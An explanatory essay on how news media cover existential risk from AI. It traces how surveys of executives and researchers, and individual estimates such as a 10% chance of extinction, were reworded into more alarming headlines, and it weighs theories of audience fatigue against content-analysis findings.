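# News coverage of existential risk from AI: public concern and audience fatigue

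## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about it for years before it became regular news in 2023. At the end of May that year, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading AI companies, joined researchers in signing a 22-word statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. A week later, Jon Allsop and Mike Laws wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023) that journalists might have to get used to covering AI in such terms. That June, *TIME* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover with the letters A and I highlighted, as described in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI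 panic*. Similar stories have appeared periodically since, and commentators disagree about whether the repetition has made the public more worried, less worried or just tired.

In June 2023, a reader might come across Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, a CNN report on a survey of chief executives at a Yale conference. Over the next three years, she sees the same message again as researchers resign from AI companies and say why, and employees sign open letters. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon leaves the AI company Anthropic and accuses it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements from such companies since 2023. By then, the reader might have stopped opening these stories. She might open them but no longer believe them, or believe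 them but feel little. She might also be as frightened as ever but care more about her rent.

People use the word "fatigue" for all of these. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026), the page for a podcast episode, says that "we just stopped talking about the end of the world." That claim is about conversation, and people can stop discussing a danger without changing their minds about it. Six months later, Coxon's resignation had people talking about the subject again. *AI Fatigue*, an essay in the magazine Hungarian Conservative, complains instead that the hype around AI in general leaves many people overwhelmed. Someone could be sick of hearing about chatbots at work without ever having read about extinction.

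### Agenda setting, salience and framing

Agenda setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people think are important. The classic test is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the political news in nine outlets serving those voters. The emphasis the outlets gave each issue in their major stories correlated with the voters' judgments at .967, where 1 would be perfect agreement. McCombs and Shaw quoted the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who thought the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about."

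They cautioned that the correlation did not prove that the news influenced voters, since editors may also follow their readers' interests, although the national outlets in the study were unlikely to be following Chapel Hill's. They had also compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so they could not show that any one person's view had shifted. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes a later Swedish study by Adam Shehata and Jesper Strömbäck that goes somewhat further. In that study, issues with more coverage came to seem more important to the public over time, while issues low on the media's agenda showed no such effect. If this holds for AI, only sustained coverage would make the issue seem more important to the public, and an occasional alarming headline may have no effect.

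Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important. The usual measure is a question that Gallup (2026) asks Americans without offering a list of answers: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reports that in February 2026, 29% named government or poor leadership and 20% named immigration. Because the question asks for the most important problem, someone who is terrified of AI but more worried about Congress does not add to AI's score.

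Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue a story stresses, which shapes how readers understand it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that frames typically define a problem, diagnose its causes, pass moral judgment and suggest remedies, though a given text may do only some of this. His best-known example comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who told people that a disease would kill 600 and offered a choice of programmes. The safe option was chosen by 72% of people when it was described as saving 200, but by 22% when it was described as letting 400 die. Entman also uses "salience" to mean how noticeable a piece of information is in a text, not how high an issue ranks in public opinion.

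In the Yale survey, 58% of the same chief executives said the catastrophe could never happen and that they were "not worried" (Fortune, 2023), and an editor could likewise have built an accurate headline on that figure. The meaning of a probability also depends on its setting. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. To people outside, it sounds like an aircraft maker's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of disaster before take-off. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the framing of such warnings is more objectionable than the numbers, particularly the assumption that the people who build the technology must know best.

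### Five outcomes that "fatigue" runs together

Attention is the easiest outcome to count, because researchers can record whether people open a story, search for a term or share a post. But it is a poor guide to the other outcomes. According to Lichtenberg, Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while a comparable resignation from Anthropic seven months earlier reached roughly 1 million in its first 48 hours. Public belief in the danger surely did not grow a hundredfold in between. Falling attention is also ambiguous. A reader may practise news avoidance, which means deliberately turning away from news in general or on one issue, or she may have made up her mind in 2023 and see no need to read the argument again.

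Belief is whether a person thinks the danger is real and how likely she thinks it is. Worry is how she feels about it. Surveys can measure worry only through what people report, so "concern" means how worried people say they are about a danger when a survey asks. Belief and concern can look far apart, as they did in two polls from the autumn of 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI.

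The two results are compatible, because people can reasonably be concerned about a catastrophe they think improbable, just as they insure against house fires they don't expect. But part of the gap comes from how pollsters add up answers. Quinnipiac's 73% combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were somewhat concerned, and the 38% is much closer to the other poll's 33%. A newspaper that compared last year's "high risk" figure with this year's "concerned" figure would report a surge that had not happened. An average can also stay fairly level while groups' views diverge, as those of liberals and conservatives have in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

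Priority is where the danger ranks among everything a person wants dealt with, and salience is the measure of it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the polling firm YouGov showed the twenty-two-word statement to 1,001 US voters in July 2023, and 70% agreed with it. Agreeing that something "should be a global priority" doesn't show where a person ranks it, because a respondent can agree to any number of global priorities in the same interview. A ranking is a stricter test, though its value depends on what it ranks. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI "harming the political process" came third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh in Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears, both ahead of climate change. Those fears are about politics and money, so they are weak evidence of concern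 about extinction. A ranking of fears also differs from a ranking of what people want their government to work on first.

Willingness to act covers what a person would support, sign, pay for or vote on. It need not depend on concern. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Only 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% of respondents backed the standards without that concern. They may have been thinking of fraud or jobs, or may like product standards in general. Telling an interviewer that one supports a rule also takes almost no effort, and it predicts little about who would change their vote over it.

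The reader from 2023 could therefore have stopped opening AI stories in 2024 and still think the danger is real, worry about it sometimes, rank it below housing, and vote for a safety law. An analyst would call her fatigued if they had only her clicks, but alarmed if they had only her answer on safety standards.

### The four links in the popular claim

The usual story about fatigue makes four claims: that coverage comes in waves, that coverage raises concern, that repetition tires the audience, and that a tired audience becomes less concerned. Each can be true or false regardless of the others. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the whole story would have only about a 41% chance of being true.

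The claim about waves is more about news organizations and the public as a whole than about individual psychology. An attention cycle is the rise and fall of news and public attention to an issue, which need not follow the size of the problem. If AI coverage follows such cycles, a few quiet months may mean only that editors had other stories to run. That lull would not show audience fatigue, because readers had few articles to tire of.

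Agenda-setting research is about how important people think an issue is, though people often cite it as evidence that coverage raises concern. McCombs and Shaw themselves thought the media might have little influence on the direction or intensity of attitudes. A run of extinction stories could move AI up the public's list of national problems without changing how worried readers are, or it could frighten people who still name inflation when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem. Evidence for one effect is therefore not evidence for the other.

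Issue fatigue is the boredom, annoyance and overload people feel about a news issue when they think they have seen too much of it. How much is too much varies, so one person may feel overloaded after three articles while another may read thirty with interest. People can only tire of warnings they have taken in, and on the day of the twenty-two-word statement CNN (2023) was already writing that the message "isn't cutting through the noise of everyday life."

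Commentators take the step from tiredness to lower concern for granted more often than the other three, though it is the least obvious. A person can be tired of news about a war and still be appalled by the war. Her concern may even cause the tiredness, if she avoids the stories because they upset her. Repetition might also increase belief, because people tend to judge a statement truer when they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lichtenberg suggests that something similar happens in whole societies through what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because it keeps appearing, whatever the evidence for it. On that account, three years of headlines may have helped produce the reaction to Coxon.

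### Rival explanations of falling concern

If repeated polls did find concern falling after a long run of warnings, fatigue would be only one possible explanation. Another is habituation, a weaker emotional response to a stimulus after repeated exposure, which can occur without boredom or annoyance.

The cry-wolf effect is a loss of belief in warnings after earlier warnings were not followed by the event. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists older forecasts of technological doom, including overpopulation, that civilization has so far survived. People can only look back on extinction warnings that have not come true, because no one would survive one that had. The executives in the Yale survey spoke of five to ten years, a range that ends between 2028 and 2033, so their warning about AI has not yet failed. But readers may not keep track of such dates and may count every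 quiet year as a false alarm.

Distrust of the speaker is different because it can be present from the first headline. CJR recorded that within days of the 2023 statement, critics were saying industry leaders hyped the threat to sound powerful and responsible. Serazio (2026) makes much the same charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Long-standing distrust would explain a low level of concern, but it would have to have grown to explain a fall.

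The simplest of the five explanations is displacement, in which other news crowds out AI. Gallup finished its February 2026 interviews twelve days before the United States and Israel launched strikes on Iran. An event of that size can reorder a list of national problems within a week, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

| Explanation | What it predicts if concern falls |
|---|---|
| Issue fatigue | The fall is largest among people who feel overexposed to AI stories and have begun to skip them. |
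| Habituation | Each similar story stirs less emotion, belief in the danger holds, and an unfamiliar kind of story revives the worry. |
| Cry-wolf effect | Belief itself drops, most of all among people who remember earlier warnings that came to nothing. |
| Distrust of the speaker | Warnings from AI executives lose force, while the same warning from someone with nothing to sell keeps it. |
| Displacement by other news | AI loses priority while another story dominates and regains it once that story passes. |

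Several of these could operate at once, even in the same person. A ten-point fall in concern on a single poll question is compatible with every row of the table. To tell them apart, researchers would want a panel survey, in which they question the same people more than once, and they would have to ask them separately what they had read, what they believed, how worried they were and whom they trusted.

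## How surveys of executives and experts become headlines

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, holds summits for chief executives and polls them at the events. His June 2023 summit, held online, drew more than 250 leaders from business, media, government, academia and entertainment, according to Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future*. At the event, 119 chief executives answered questions about AI. CNN got the results as an exclusive, and news sites from Idaho to Pakistan soon published versions of them.

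### Fifty chief executives

Egan, who wrote CNN's story, reported that 8% of the 119 executives, or about ten people, said AI could destroy humanity in five years. Another 34% said ten years, and the remaining 58% said it could never happen. The 42% in his headline is the sum of the first two groups, or 50 people.

Sonnenfeld did not draw his 119 names at random from all chief executives. If he had, the usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 119), or about 9 percentage points, and the true share would probably lie between 33% and 51%. Taylor (2023) noted in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that the summit was invitation-only. The 119 had accepted an invitation from a particular professor and then chosen to answer his questions. No formula gives a margin of error for such a sample, because nobody knows what the absent executives would have said.

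Who answers a survey can matter more than how many people do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an audience at Harvard that had chosen to attend an event on AI existential risk. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 50.5%. AI researchers answering a nearly identical question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. Sonnenfeld's guests had come for a broader programme, so they were probably less unusual than the Harvard audience, but it is hard to say which way they leaned.

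Egan did not print the question, which makes the answers harder to interpret. If the executives could choose only five years, ten years or never, someone who thought a catastrophe was possible in thirty years had no accurate answer. The people who chose "never" also seem to have been agreeing both that AI could not destroy humanity and that they were not worried.

Egan also reported that 42% of the executives thought the potential catastrophe of AI was overstated and 58% thought it was not. The share who thought AI could never destroy humanity was also 58%. Those two 58% shares add up to 116%, so at least 16% of the executives, about 19 people, must have given both answers. The answers don't necessarily conflict, because an executive might be sure that AI will never kill everyone but still expect it to cause a ruinous cyberattack or put millions out of work, and might call either of those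 a catastrophe.

Chief Executive reports the second result differently, saying that 42% thought AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% thought it could not. That would resolve the puzzle, because the same share thought AI could destroy humanity. But Egan's version is probably right. Both accounts agree that the executives were asked whether the *opportunity* of AI was "overstated", and Sonnenfeld would naturally have asked about the danger in the same way. A reporter could then have misread "yes, it's overstated" as "yes, there could be a catastrophe".

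### From "has the potential to" to "will"

Egan wrote that 42% of the executives "say AI has the potential to destroy humanity five to ten years from now." That is a fairly weak claim, because people don't expect everything they think possible. Egan's headline used "could", which readers can take as either a bare possibility or a serious chance. Chief Executive reported that the same 42% said "they expected it might", which is a stronger claim.

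Other writers then changed Egan's wording. Taylor's headline attributed "fear" to almost half of chief executives, though her article kept his milder wording. In *42 Percent of CEOs Think AI May Destroy Humanity This Decade*, Al-Sibai wrote that they thought AI could "quite literally destroy our species." Her headline also shortened the timeframe, since "this decade" ends around 2030 and ten years from June 2023 runs to 2033. Only the 8% who said five years, about ten people, had clearly named a date within the decade, but her headline attributed that view to about fifty. She also described the executives as coming from Fortune 500 companies, though Egan had written only of "a cross-section of business".

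The strongest version of the claim appeared six days after the summit, in The Express Tribune's *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* (2023). The Pakistani newspaper left the percent sign out of its headline, which made the number of CEOs too low by about eight. It called the 42% a "vast majority" in the subheading and wrote in the first sentence that a large number of chief executives "believe that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity." Further down, it gave the correct split, including the 58% who thought this would never happen.

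The Express Tribune's writer probably worked from Al-Sibai's article, because both contain the same error. Egan reported that 87% of the executives did not think the opportunity of AI was overstated. Al-Sibai and the Express Tribune both gave the figure as 83%, which can't be right, because Al-Sibai's other figure was 13% and the two should add up to 100%. Al-Sibai's article was itself a rewrite of CNN's story about a poll that CNN had not conducted.

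Dubai Eye's *Top CEOs fear AI could pose a threat to humanity* made executives on both sides of the question sound more alarmed than they were. The radio station wrote that 34% "anticipated the potential destruction of humanity within a decade" and that 58% considered it "highly unlikely", but the 58% had said it could never happen.

Omissions were sometimes a bigger problem than the choice of verbs. In *Industry's Top CEOs Say AI Has The Potential to Destroy Humanity*, a column for Entrepreneur, Tsipursky kept CNN's cautious phrase in the headline but never mentioned the 58%. He called the executives realists and wrote that they met "in the hallowed halls of Yale University", although the meeting was online. He also listed some of the participants, starting with Walmart's Doug McMillon, and copied CNN's misspelling of McMillon's name. CNN had reported who took part but not how each person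 voted, so McMillon might have been in either group. Chief Executive's report quoted him as saying that his company often felt "only limited by our imaginations."

These writers need not have been dishonest. A headline has room for about ten words, and "has the potential to" uses four. Writers who rework another outlet's story also have to change the wording, and the synonym that comes to mind is often slightly stronger. But a handful of rewrites can't show how common this was. Fischer-Lauder (2023) kept "has the potential to" in the text of *AI Could Destroy Humanity in 5-10 Years, 42% of CEOs Say*, and other writers surely did too.

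### How many surveys of executives there were

At least thirteen websites besides CNN's own published the Yale figure, and all of them were referring to the same fifty people. Such repetition can make the coverage since 2023 seem like a series of surveys in which executives kept giving the same warning. Three of the sites, KTVZ, KRDO and East Idaho News, ran Egan's text under his name. OODA Loop reposted his opening paragraphs, the Lifeboat Foundation reposted Al-Sibai's, and Virgin Radio Dubai's *Top CEOs fear AI could pose a threat to humanity* was a copy of Dubai Eye's story. Only Chief Executive seems to have done its own reporting on the event.

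The later Yale summits produced much less coverage of this kind. *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2024) covers the June 2024 summit and is mostly about business uses. The head of Chipotle described a robot that makes tortilla chips, and the head of Kroger said simulations of its shops had halved checkout times. Several speakers raised concerns about cybersecurity, public trust, and how much electricity and water AI uses. If Sonnenfeld repeated the extinction question that year, the result didn't become a famous headline.

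He polled executives about AI catastrophe again in September 2026, at a closed meeting in Washington. Donald Trump had said earlier that week that the catastrophic danger of AI was a hoax. *Ancaman AI Bukan Hoaks Ini Kata Bos Besar*, an Indonesian article from jabarpos.id, relays a Wall Street Journal report that 93% of the executives who answered said Trump was wrong. In the same poll, 88% thought he should raise cooperation on AI safety guidelines with China's president, and about three-quarters expected he would not push for shared limits.

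The 93% and the 42% come from different questions, so they don't show that alarm among executives more than doubled. An executive who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% would still deny that the risk is a hoax. She could also deny it while believing, like the 58% in 2023, that AI will never destroy humanity, because a catastrophe can be far less severe than that. The 2026 question was also partly about Trump, and executives could answer it anonymously, which the Journal said many preferred.

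Other surveys have asked executives about different fears. Fortune (2025) reported that 74% of chief executives surveyed for Dataiku said they could lose their jobs within two years if they failed to deliver results with AI. Dataiku sells AI software to companies, so it has an interest in executives believing this.

There seem to have been two widely reported Yale polls touching on AI catastrophe in a little over three years, and only one of them asked about the destruction of humanity. This matters little to a reader who is tired of the story, because she has still seen it thirteen times, even though all the versions came from one afternoon. It matters more to a reader who believes the danger is more likely because so many surveys of executives agree, since he has counted one survey many times.

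### What AI researchers answered

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has led four rounds of surveys of researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each has drawn attention. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she notes that the paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, and complains that misunderstandings have since led people to underrate her methods.

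Her team invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. The 2022 round drew 738 responses, about 17% of those invited. The 2023 round, which the team described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), drew 2,778, or about 15%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, describes the latest round. In December 2024 the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses.

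These are far better samples than Sonnenfeld's, because the team invited people from a defined list whether or not they had shown interest in the danger. But nine in ten of those invited in 2024 did not reply, and they may differ from those who did. Portfolio adds that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences the list came from. These researchers' views may matter most, because they see the newest systems first.

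In the most often quoted question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of ..." This covers more than extinction, and could fairly include a future in which humans live comfortably but machines make every important decision. The question has no deadline, although another version is limited to the next 100 years.

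In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the version without a deadline, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median is the middle answer, and a few very high answers can raise the mean well above it. Suppose nine researchers answer 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is almost 16%, though six of the nine said 10% or less. A reporter can accurately write that the typical researcher said 5% or that researchers on average said 16%, but the two sentences leave very different impressions.

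Some reporters misdescribed the 5% median. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) called it the "mean prediction", which made the researchers' average look less than a third as high as it was. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* reported that more than 1,500 researchers agree on a 5% chance that superhuman AI "will cause human extinction". It left out disempowerment and presented the median of widely varying guesses as a consensus.

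The most striking way to report the survey is to count the respondents above some threshold. Felton quoted the authors as saying that, depending on the wording, 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents gave "a greater than 10 percent chance" of extinction or severe disempowerment. DailyAI reported a range with the same upper end, but described it as the share giving *at least* 10%. The difference matters because 10% is an obvious round number to choose when one has little idea, and answers of exactly 10% count only under "at least 10%".

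Round numbers also complicate the comparison between 2023 and 2024. On the general question, Portfolio reports that the median rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When the team combined all three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If a few percent of them had answered 5% instead, the combined median would have been below 10%. The researchers probably did become somewhat more pessimistic, but a headline saying that the typical AI researcher's estimate had doubled in a year would exaggerate the change, even though it would be true.

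Wording made an even larger difference when the team asked about dates. Portfolio reports that respondents saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the team asked instead when all *occupations* could be automated, respondents gave 2098. The team said it was not clear why the gap was so large. If changing "tasks" to "occupations" can move a forecast by 56 years, a probability of extinction shouldn't be treated as a precise measure of what researchers believe either.

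AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026, when researchers' warnings were already widely reported. Portfolio's writer noted that the answers were more than 18 months old and argued from them that that month's fears were not new. That seems right. The answers can't show how researchers reacted to the events of 2026, because researchers gave them before those events happened.

The technology site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* led with the finding that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In the same survey, 48.5% expected AI to have a fairly good or very good long-term effect on humanity, and 9.7% expected an extremely bad one. A month later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems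 and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured "slowing or stopping" frontier development. This was probably the Cybernews survey again, in which case both articles could be accurate, because the larger figure would also include researchers who wanted to stop development. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points.

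### The forecasters who gave lower numbers

All of these researchers work on AI, which could bias them in either direction: they might exaggerate their field's importance, or be reluctant to think that their work could kill people. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict rare and important events, collected forecasts from both subject experts and superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate at predicting events like elections and wars. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

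It is hard to know which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. The superforecasters may also have known less about AI than the experts did. But the experts had often chosen their field because it worried them, which would push their estimates up for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The two groups exchanged arguments during the tournament and still ended far apart, so unfamiliarity with the other side's case does not fully explain the gap.

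By January 2024, an editor could have given the chance of an AI catastrophe as 0.4%, 3%, 5% or 16%, and cited a serious survey for each. The lower numbers make a duller story, and writers tend to leave them out when they summarize. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) mentioned the tournament in one sentence, saying it had put extinction from AI this century "near 3 per cent". That was the experts' figure, and the article didn't mention the superforecasters.

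IDM itself covered a different panel, run by MIT researchers, in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the panel counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina, which cost more than $100 billion, would meet that definition. Readers who took "catastrophic" in the headline to mean the end of humanity would have imagined something far worse than many of the experts had in mind.

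Bloomberg treated the institute's work more generously. In a September 2026 article, published in Greek by insider.gr as *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, it asked whether AI would kill everyone. Its best answer was that nobody knows, and its second-best was "probably not", though with the odds of extinction still worryingly high. Bloomberg preferred the institute's surveys because they include experienced forecasters and members of the public as well as experts, and because the institute checks their predictions against what happens. That check is useful for forecasts about the next few years, but it can't settle the extinction question early enough to be useful.

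Even specialists sometimes make a careful answer simpler and more dramatic. In a later project called LEAP, the institute asked experts to predict what share of their own panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. On average they said 23%. The institute's report first described this as experts giving rapid progress a 23% chance. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to *Introducing LEAP*. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would say "rapid", they would also be certain that most of the panel would not.

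### One person's 10%

The most widely repeated estimate of existential risk from AI in September 2026 came from social media rather than a survey. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on making AI systems behave as intended, agreed with him on X. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%, and news organizations around the world repeated the estimate.

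The wording shifted much as it had in 2023. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* joined Hubinger's two statements into one. Read literally, the headline gives the odds that AI *could* kill everyone, a weaker claim than he meant, and it omits his ten-year limit. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* used the same phrase but kept the limit. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributed the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" rather than to Hubinger alone, and shortened the period from ten years to "this decade", which left about four. The article itself had both details right. Coxon had written about "the end of the decade", so whoever wrote the summary may have attached Hubinger's number to Coxon's date.

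Business Today's *Machine vs. man* also used "within the decade" and called him Van Hubinger. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* kept the qualification that "the risk from present models is low." Hubinger was worried about systems that companies might build in the coming years, but without that qualification, readers could think he meant the chatbot on their phones.

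Other researchers' statements went through similar changes. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." Losing control of AI might lead to extinction, but it is not the same thing, and the quoted words include no number.

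Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, was more careful about numbers than most headline writers. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he says that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", but he also says, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." That caveat limits how much anyone should read into the 10% figure, and it is easy to leave out.

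By then, a reader could have come across 10% in several places. The figures mostly referred to different things, but the reader could reasonably have thought that independent sources were confirming one another.

| Where the 10% comes from | What would happen | By when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of AI researchers in December 2024 | Extinction, or permanent and severe loss of human power | No deadline | Portfolio |
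| 272 experts on the MIT panel, who put 18 separate risks above 10% | Harm that could be as small as $100 billion in losses | 2030 | IDM |
| Hubinger's own estimate, "more than 10%" | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Los Angeles Times |
| Hinton, agreeing that 10% is not unreasonable | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | International Business Times |

Estimates by famous individuals range even more widely than these surveys suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven, from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The middle estimate is about 20%, four times the median in the 2023 survey of researchers. This is partly because people who see no serious danger rarely publish a number, so such lists overrepresent people who think about it a great deal. According to the paper, some estimates are for extinction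 and others for a permanent loss of power.

A single person's estimate does have one advantage over a survey, because readers can ask how he reached it and what would change his mind. Hubinger works on the problem every day and can see systems that outsiders can't, so his estimate is worth reporting as one informed opinion. News stories tend to drop this context as the number becomes familiar. Later that month, The Straits Times ran a Reuters story about a public opinion poll under the headline *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. It gave Hubinger's 10% as background in a single sentence, without explaining where the number came from.

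## What content analyses show about the coverage

Researchers measure how much AI news concerns extinction through content analysis, the systematic coding of a sample of news texts for topics, sources, tone or frames. The headlines about fifty Yale executives and Evan Hubinger's 10% can't show this share, because they were all about extinction to begin with. Readers' impressions also differ, since one reader may remember *TIME*'s cover and assume that the subject dominates AI news, while another remembers mostly chatbots and share prices.

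### How researchers count the news

The choice of outlets, dates and search terms can change the result of a content analysis. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, searched eight newspapers from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States for "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents. They left out the abbreviation "AI" because it brought up too many irrelevant results, such as authors' initials. Their search returned 2,594 articles, but it would have missed any that used only the abbreviation. They dropped articles that mentioned AI without discussing it, such as event listings, and kept 1,588.

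The choice of outlets often depends on what researchers can download. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) started with 1.2 million links to English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept only national news outlets with a rating for political leaning, which left about 163,000 links. Because of paywalls and dead pages, they could retrieve the text of only 42,853 articles, from 27 countries. Older research relies more on paywalled news. According to Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, the New York Times was the main source of data in six of the most comprehensive earlier studies, although most people get their news from free sites.

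People who code articles by hand don't always agree, so researchers have several of them code the same texts and compare the results. Raw agreement overstates how reliable the coders are, because two people choosing at random between two labels would agree half the time. The usual scores correct for this, with 0 meaning no better than guessing and 1 meaning perfect agreement. With two labels, coders who agree on 85% of articles score (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. Zai and colleagues' eleven coders also scored 0.70 when deciding which frame a passage used, though they had more than two to choose from. That score is acceptable, but careful people still often read the same passage differently.

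Software can classify far more articles than people can, but it makes its own mistakes. Allaham and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, summarize the harms mentioned in each article and sort the summaries into categories. Two of the researchers had already sorted 1,060 of these summaries by hand and agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.97. GPT-4o put 155 of the same summaries, about 15%, into a plainly wrong category.

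The rule for combining coders' answers affects how often a fear is counted. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, paid three online workers to read each paragraph about AI and tick any hopes or fears it expressed. In a test on fears about military uses, 81% of the paragraphs ticked by at least one worker really expressed the fear. Requiring two ticks raised this to 100% but lost 41% of the genuine cases. Because many of the fears were rare, they chose to accept a single tick, so their counts of rare fears may be somewhat too high.

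### How much of the coverage is about extinction

Fast and Horvitz cover the longest period, analyzing the New York Times from 1986 to 2016. Of more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI, they found 231 (less than 3%) that raised the loss of human control over it. The share of AI articles expressing this fear had more than tripled from a very low level in the 1980s. Their category covered film-like scenarios in which people lose control of powerful machines, not all of which end in extinction.

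In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles with AI as a central topic, published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Only "a few" mentioned a threat to the existence of humanity, and only five mentioned massive job losses. More than half discussed things that AI did badly. The articles all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they are useful as a baseline for later coverage but not as evidence about coverage today.

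The 27-country study gives the best available figure for the years when extinction became regular news. GPT-4o found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of the 42,853 articles, and 7.24% of those mentioned existential risk. That is about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all the AI articles in the sample. Of the articles reporting harms, 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as lost jobs and election deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal risks and threats to rights, such as privacy violations and discrimination. Among the six categories that the researchers thought GPT-4o had sorted well enough to report, only environmental risk was rarer, at 1.86%.

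The share about extinction itself was probably smaller, because the category also included losses of control that lead to war or cyber conflict. GPT-4o's missed cases and wrong labels partly offset each other in the total. In each category the researchers reported, it caught at least 70% of the cases that people had identified, but in some categories only a little over 60% of its labels were right. If it caught 70% of the existential cases and 65% of its labels were right, then for every 100 real cases it would have found 70 and wrongly added about 38, so its total of about 108 would be only slightly too high.

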